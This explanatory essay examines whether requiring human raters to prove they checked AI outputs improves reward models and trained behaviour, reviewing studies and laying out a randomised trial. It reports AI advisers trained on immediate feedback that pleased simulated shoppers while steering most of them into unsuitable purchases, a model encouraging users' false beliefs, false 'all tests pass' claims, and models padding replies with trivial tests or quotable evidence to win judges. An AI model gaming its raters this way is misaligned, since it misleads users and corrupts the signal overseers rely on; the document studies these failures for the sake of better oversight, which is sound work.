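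Requiring proof makes sense when a check can settle the question. Suppose a vote costs $1 without proof and $4 with it, and the developer has $4,000. It can buy 4,000 ordinary votes or 1,000 votes from raters who all ran the tests. Under the earlier assumptions, where 20% of raters check and the rest judge by polish, B loses with 42% of the 4,000 votes but wins with 90% of the 1,000. If the question is which reply has the friendlier tone, running the tests doesn't help, and the larger sample halves the margin of error for the same money.

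Requiring proof also reduces how many people take part. In Mayzlin and colleagues' data, hotels averaged 42 reviews on Expedia and 120 on TripAdvisor, although the sites differed in more than the purchase rule. Ordinary chatbot users rarely even press a feedback button, so requiring proof first would leave hardly any feedback. For paid annotators, the form should include the answer "I couldn't check this". Without it, a rater whose test environment has crashed must either give up the payment or make something up.

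Paying raters for proof that they checked avoids discarding the votes that lack it, but the effect on ratings depends on who pays and what for. Park and colleagues studied Amazon reviews whose writers disclosed that the seller had given them a free or discounted product. These reviews averaged 0.48 stars more than verified reviews of the same product. The same reviewers gave 0.17 stars more when they had received such a product than when they had not. Reviews for Amazon's Vine programme, in which Amazon itself hands out free products from many brands, had the same ratings as verified reviews. Because Vine reviewers also received free products, Park and colleagues conclude that the inflation comes from the seller's interest in the rating.

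Raters should therefore be paid the same whether their check confirms a reply or finds a fault, and whichever reply they choose. The form should also ask for proof in both cases, whether the check confirms a reply or faults it, since participants in Beck and colleagues' study accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting one meant extra work.

Payment also gives raters a reason to fake proof. Suppose the bonus is $4 and a rater values their time at $30 an hour. A real check takes six minutes, which costs them $3 and leaves a gain of $1. Faking takes one minute and leaves $3.50. If an audit catches a rater faking, they lose the bonus and $10 of future work, so the expected loss from faking is $14 times the chance of an audit. Checking pays better than faking only if the developer audits at least 18% of proofs. If faking takes five minutes instead of one, auditing 4% is enough. Designing proof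 that is hard to fake can therefore be cheaper than hiring more auditors. This calculation assumes that audits are always right, and raters need a way to appeal when they aren't.

A developer who records proof and weights votes by it doesn't exclude anyone and can change the weights later. The table shows B's share of the votes in the same example, where 20 of 100 raters check and attach proof. In the last column, another 20 attach fake proof and judge by polish.

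| Weight of a vote with proof | B's share, all proofs genuine | B's share, half of proofs fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as other votes) | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 50% | 47% |
| 5 | 63% | 53% |
| 10 | 73% | 56% |
| Only votes with proof count | 90% | 60% |

If all the proofs are genuine, B wins once a vote with proof counts more than twice as much as one without. If half are genuine, the weight has to be above three. If fewer than a third are genuine, no weight is enough. Weighting also makes the result less precise, because it relies more heavily on fewer people. With a weight of five, the 100 votes are as informative as about 56 equally weighted ones.

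The record has an effect only if the developer acts on it. Amazon once required paid reviewers to disclose their reward, which in theory let shoppers discount the praise. Park and colleagues found that the disclosed reviews still increased sales, and that buyers were more likely to leave one-star ratings afterwards. A training program can discount ratings more consistently than shoppers discount reviews, but someone still has to decide by how much.

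Weights can also distort the mix of tasks. If raters attach proof to 60% of coding comparisons and 5% of essay comparisons, weighting those comparisons five times as heavily makes coding count for much more in training than the developer intended. The developer can prevent this by rescaling the weights so that each type of task keeps its original share of the total.

To choose the weights, the developer can compare how often votes with and without proof pick the correct reply in planted-error pairs. If the pairs are balanced for polish, as before, raters who go by polish will be right only half of the time. Their votes should get no weight on correctness, though they may still be useful for judging tone. If votes with proof do no better, raters are faking the proof or the check is too weak to find the mistakes, and the developer should change the proof it asks for before paying for more.

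## Test whether requiring proof changes which behaviours are rewarded

A developer who requires raters to prove they checked an output hopes to train a better-behaved model, such as one that makes fewer false claims about passing tests. A direct test would collect labels from two groups of raters, only one of which had to show proof, and train a model on each set. No published study appears to have done this with human raters, but several have tested part of the idea, mostly by changing what raters could see before they judged.

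### Rate the advice after seeing the outcome

The closest experiment is *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). Liang and colleagues trained AI advisers, including the shopping assistants described earlier, with two kinds of feedback. For immediate feedback, a judge rated a conversation as soon as it ended. For hindsight feedback, the judge first learned how the customer's decision had turned out, such as whether the television they bought really had 8K resolution.

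An AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, supplied all the training labels by playing the customer, simulating the outcome and choosing the better of two conversations. The experiment therefore shows how better-informed ratings affect training, but not whether human raters would provide them.

The advisers worked in three settings, which were an online shop, restaurant recommendations and online courses. In each conversation, the adviser's table listed three options, each with a price and eight features. For each setting, the judge provided 10,000 comparisons for training. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's final decision by its true utility:

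- 0 if the customer chose nothing
- −1 if the chosen option lacked the feature the customer needed
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid

A customer who pays $1,500 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $1,200 scores 0.8.

The table gives the shop results for a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, while DPO trains without one.

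| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

No customer can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They would have been better off buying nothing, yet their satisfaction was almost perfect. With Llama 3 advisers, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility for restaurants and courses.

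Hindsight works because the adviser can influence a customer's expectations but not the simulator's output. The simulator isn't given the conversation, so its mistakes add noise that the adviser can't exploit. Even when Liang and colleagues used the adviser's own small model as the simulator, true utility under PPO was 0.12. Proof of checking should likewise come from a source the model can't write to, such as the labelling tool's test log.

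Liang and colleagues also prove that later ratings are more accurate. If a judge sees N steps of the outcome, the judged difference in value between two conversations is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before it. If each day counts 90% as much as the previous day, waiting another week roughly halves the largest possible error.

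### What shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested the finished models with 200 participants in ten shopping scenarios. They randomly gave half the participants an assistant trained on immediate feedback and the other half one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their needs. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

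| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected ratings only at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants. The differences after the outcome are large, but the assistants' answers were written in advance for ten scenarios, so the 200 participants did not provide 200 independent conversations.

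The training also affected tasks unrelated to shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of tests of trustworthiness, Llama 3's average accuracy on hallucination tasks was 44% before training, 43% after immediate feedback and 50% after hindsight. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, its question-answering accuracy fell from 57% to 50% with immediate feedback and rose to 58% with hindsight. A measure of how far answers shifted to suit users' stated preferences changed little, from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate feedback and 0.667 with hindsight. Hindsight therefore improved some results and mainly avoided the damage from immediate feedback on others.

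Unlike most of the studies below, *RLHS* measured trained behaviour. It also tested proof under close to ideal conditions, since every judge received a relevant result without having to look for it.

### Ratings from users who acted on the advice

Real users don't always find out how good the advice was. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran an AI classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used it to find conversations in which Claude might have encouraged a false belief, made a moral judgement for the user or scripted a personal decision.

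Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these effects got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. But the share was below average where the text suggested that the user had acted on a moral judgement or a script. In a separate sample, some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

This resembles the drop in shoppers' ratings, but the evidence is weaker. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations rather than following the same users before and after they acted. The signs they used to identify users who had acted often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings partly follow from the definition. Anthropic says selection bias may also have affected the ratings.

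False beliefs were the exception, because users who had adopted one and seemed to act on it still gave more thumbs-ups than average. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still believed they were right. Using an output doesn't expose a mistake if the user interprets the result through the same false belief. A user's report after use is therefore poor proof unless it includes a fact someone else can confirm.

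Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard Anthropic reward model on 360 prompts designed to provoke such replies. Selecting the reply it scored highest, from as many as 32, had little effect on the share of problematic replies. The reward model didn't have the strong bias of the thumbs data, but didn't correct the problem. The study covers user reactions and a reward model, but not the behaviour of a model trained on either.

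### Raters who had to look things up

The closest test of required checks with human raters is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the company Skywork AI. The same annotators reviewed three similar sets of preference pairs under different rules. For one set, they saw only the conversation and the two replies. For another, they also saw notes on the task and on what a good reply should contain. For the third, under the full rules, they had to use a search engine to check facts and have an AI model run code to check whether it was correct.

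| Review added to the starting data | Average reward model score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| Conversation and replies only | 71.4 |
| With notes | 72.1 |
| With notes and required checks | 74.2 |

The 2.1-point difference between the last two rows is the best estimate of what the checks added. Before the review, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from the simplest review could be chance. The gain from the full rules is less likely to be chance, but those rules also let annotators consult leading AI models, which may explain part of the gain. This comparison measured only reward models, so it doesn't show whether a language model trained with the best one would behave differently.

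Requiring people to check can also greatly reduce the number of votes. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a comparison site that runs the code in both replies, so that visitors can try the programs before they vote. The site shows both results together to stop visitors from favouring the faster model. It collected 14,123 conversations in five months. The researchers kept only comparisons with at least two exchanges and a code run, which left 4,731 votes, about a third as many. The paper doesn't report how many were lost to each rule. The study also had no group that voted without running the code, so it can't show how much seeing the results changed people's votes.

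Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did use comparison groups. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, after an AI fact-checker had researched each one. Nine groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's work, and a tenth got no help. The main comparison covered the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least certain about.

Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were correct 84% to 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did worse than unaided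 raters when it was wrong.

Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy. In this later round, which used the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters everything, including the fact-checker's verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues measured only labels, and they offered evidence without requiring anyone to use it. Their results suggest that a developer should keep testing a proof requirement, because a rule that helps new raters may waste experienced raters' time.

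### AI judges with search and code tools

Researchers can isolate the effect of checking more easily with an AI judge because they can switch its tools on and off. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges web search and a way to run code. On hard programming problems, one judge's accuracy rose from 38% to 72%. Without tools, it did worse than chance because it favoured faulty AI-written programs over correct existing solutions.

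The gains were smaller elsewhere. On long factual texts, the same judge improved only from 78% to 80%, although a judge with simpler instructions went from 63% to 81%. On difficult maths problems, one judge without tools beat every judge that had them. On simple programming tasks, where judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by as much as 9%.

Human annotators also judged the factual texts, which contained planted errors. They called 18% of the pairs a tie and chose the correct text in 76.8% of the rest. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue may explain why people missed errors that the best AI judges caught.

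Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 AI models to predict the votes on their site, with and without the results of running the code. Thirteen were more accurate with the results. The best went from 58.7% to 66.2%, while another fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Because the human voters had also seen the programs run, part of the improvement may come from showing the AI judges what the voters saw. Both sets of experiments measured only labels and didn't train a language model on the judges' choices.

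### The case against requiring proof

A proof requirement can shift reward towards whatever is easy to check. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that paying workers for the parts of a job an employer can measure draws effort away from the parts it can't. Suppose a developer collects votes on 100 pairs of coding replies. In 40 pairs, one reply fails a test. In the other 60, both replies work but one explains the code more clearly. If the developer keeps only the votes that a test can settle, all the evidence about clarity is lost, and the remaining votes don't train the reward model to prefer clear explanations to confusing ones.

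Tone and judgement are even harder to prove. No log can show whether a reply to a bereaved person was kind, or whether the model should have asked a question before answering. Tools for checking answers can also distract a judge from what it should be assessing. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of their AI judge's mistakes and found that it had used the wrong tool in nine. In some cases, it checked facts when it should have preferred a refusal on safety grounds.

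Models may also learn to display evidence. If raters have to quote a supporting passage, they can more easily approve a reply full of quotable passages, whether or not those passages support its main claim. A coding model could add simple tests that any program would pass. Lang and colleagues' theory similarly predicts that an agent will waste effort proving its success to a suspicious judge. *RLHS* avoided the problem by keeping the evidence out of the adviser's control.

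*OpenReward* (2025) describes a reward model that uses tools before judging and, during training, gets credit for its choice of tools only when its final judgement is right. A developer could similarly base people's bonuses on whether they find planted errors rather than on how much proof they attach.

Requiring proof also narrows the group of raters. The labels in *OSReward* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, come from six computer science graduate students and three experienced researchers. The students tried the applications themselves and wrote down their reasons.

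Careful labels are also scarce because they take longer. Labelling for *OSReward* took roughly 800 hours, including review and a second check of the hardest cases.

### What 1,000 hours can buy

A developer with 1,000 hours of rating time can collect 30,000 two-minute labels or 4,000 fifteen-minute ones. The better choice depends on how often quick raters are right and whether their mistakes cancel out.

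The table compares two ways to spend about 75 minutes on one pair, 37 quick votes or five votes from raters who check. For each, it gives the chance that the majority is right, assuming the votes are independent.

| Quick raters | Majority of 37 | Raters who check | Majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time | Over 99% | Right 80% of the time | 94% |
| Right 60% of the time | 89% | Right 85% of the time | 97% |
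| Right 42% of the time | 16% | Right 90% of the time | 99% |

The last row is the earlier example, in which 20% of raters check the output and the rest judge it by its polish. Because 20% is below the one-third threshold, the developer should buy the checked labels.

If raters' mistakes are random, quick labels are often the better buy. One useful way to compare the options is to count the standard errors between the vote share and an even split. By that measure, raters who check the output would have to be right about 88% of the time to match the same spending on quick raters who are right 70% of the time, so a rise to 80% wouldn't justify the extra cost.

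Shorter checks lower the accuracy that careful raters need to match quick ones. Jain and colleagues' raters judged about 25 sentences an hour in the first round and 13 to 15 in later ones, which is between two and five minutes per sentence. At 13 an hour, raters would produce 13,000 labels in 1,000 hours and would need to be 78% accurate to match the quick raters. Developers can therefore gain as much by making checks faster, for example by running tests automatically, as by making raters more careful.

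Quick labels can also cover many more prompts, but more data doesn't always help. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unreviewed pairs to their training data, the reward model did no better than the one they started with, whereas reviewed data kept improving it. People hadn't labelled the unreviewed pairs, so this result doesn't test quick human labels. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which more data improved reward models on objective preferences but not on subjective ones.

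The developer can use 800 hours to collect 24,000 quick labels and the remaining 200 hours to collect 800 checked labels on some of the same pairs. That is enough to estimate the rate of agreement between the two kinds of label to within about three percentage points, and to see whether the quick raters tend to favour polish.

An AI judge can also help target human checks where they add most. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and used human votes for the remaining 280 of the 1,918 sentences. When the raters had evidence to help them, the combined verdicts were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. The gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same data.

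### Run a randomised trial

A trial should randomly assign raters to ordinary or proof-required rating and give both groups the same pairs. It should assign people rather than pairs because a rater who has just had to run a test may keep running tests when they are optional. Both groups should get the same hourly pay, search tool and terminal, so that the only planned difference is whether they have to submit proof. Liu and colleagues changed the tools and the rules together, so their results can't show the effect of either change alone. Raters who must submit proof will probably spend longer on each pair, so a third group could get the extra time without having to submit proof, to show how much of any improvement comes from time alone.

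The developer should mix planted-error items into the ordinary pairs. To detect a rise in correct choices from 70% to 80%, each group needs about 290 independent judgements:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. Detecting a rise to only 75% takes about 1,250 judgements per group.

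If each rater judges 20 planted-error items, with the same correlation of 0.1 as in the audit example, the developer needs 2.9 times as many judgements, or about 840 from 42 raters in each group. At fifteen minutes per judgement, the proof-required group would spend 210 hours on these items alone.

Raters who quit can make a proof requirement look more effective than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 raters check their work, and half of the other 80 quit because of the requirement. The share who check rises from 20% to 33%, although nobody has become more careful. The main analysis should therefore count all raters in the group they were assigned to, including those who quit. It can score a missing answer, or "I couldn't check this", as half right, the average score for a guess.

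The developer then trains two reward models on the ordinary pairs, without the planted-error items, using one group's labels for each model. Both should start from the same language model and use the same settings. Training each several times would show how much the results vary by chance. Because both models use the same number of labels, this comparison tests label quality. To test whether proof is worth the money, the developer can train another reward model on as many labels without proof as the labels with proof cost to collect.

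The reward models also need access to the evidence, which the reward model in the reading experiment lacked. Without it, they can learn only how often claims such as "All tests pass" are true, even from perfect labels. If the finished reward model won't have test logs, the trial should leave them out too, or the result will look better than the developer can expect in practice.

To compare which behaviours the reward models favour, the developer can have one language model write 16 replies to each of 300 new prompts. Each reward model scores the replies and selects the highest-scoring one for each prompt. Experts then run the code and open the sources in the selected replies, while other reviewers judge clarity and tone. Neither group knows which reward model selected which reply. The reviewers should count false success reports, invented citations, irrelevant displays of evidence and useful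 clarifying questions. If false reports appear in 20% of one reward model's selections, about 200 prompts are enough to detect a fall to 10%. The prompts should include tasks in which something goes wrong, because detecting a change in a rare failure would require a much larger sample.

Wu's experiments showed that the reward models' own scores can't replace this review. For the same reason, *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) used an independent judge to assess the trained model's answers.

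Reinforcement learning may produce new tricks that best-of-n selection does not reveal. If the first results favour requiring proof, the developer should train a language model with each reward model and repeat the blind review.

### Results that would count against the requirement

The developer should decide before the trial which results would lead them to drop the requirement.

| Result | Likely meaning |
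|---|---|
| Both groups find planted errors equally often | The proof is too easy to fake, or raters were already checking |
| Only raters who stay to the end do better | The requirement selected careful raters, which an entry test might do for less |
| Labels improve, but both reward models pick as many false claims | Better labels didn't change which behaviours earn reward |
| The chosen replies cite more tests and sources, but no more of their claims are true | The reward model favours displays of evidence |
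| The chosen replies are more accurate but less clear or considerate | Reward moved away from qualities that raters couldn't prove |
| Ordinary labels bought with the same budget do as well | The requirement isn't worth its cost |

A result of no difference also needs a margin of error, which is about seven percentage points either way with 290 independent judgements per group. If the groups scored the same, the trial would rule out a ten-point improvement but not a five-point one, which could still be worthwhile if the check takes little time or money.

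Mixed results could support a narrower rule. If false claims fell by half but explanations became harder to follow, the developer could require proof only for votes on correctness. If only new raters got better at catching planted errors, the developer could require proof during a rater's first weeks and then switch to occasional audits.
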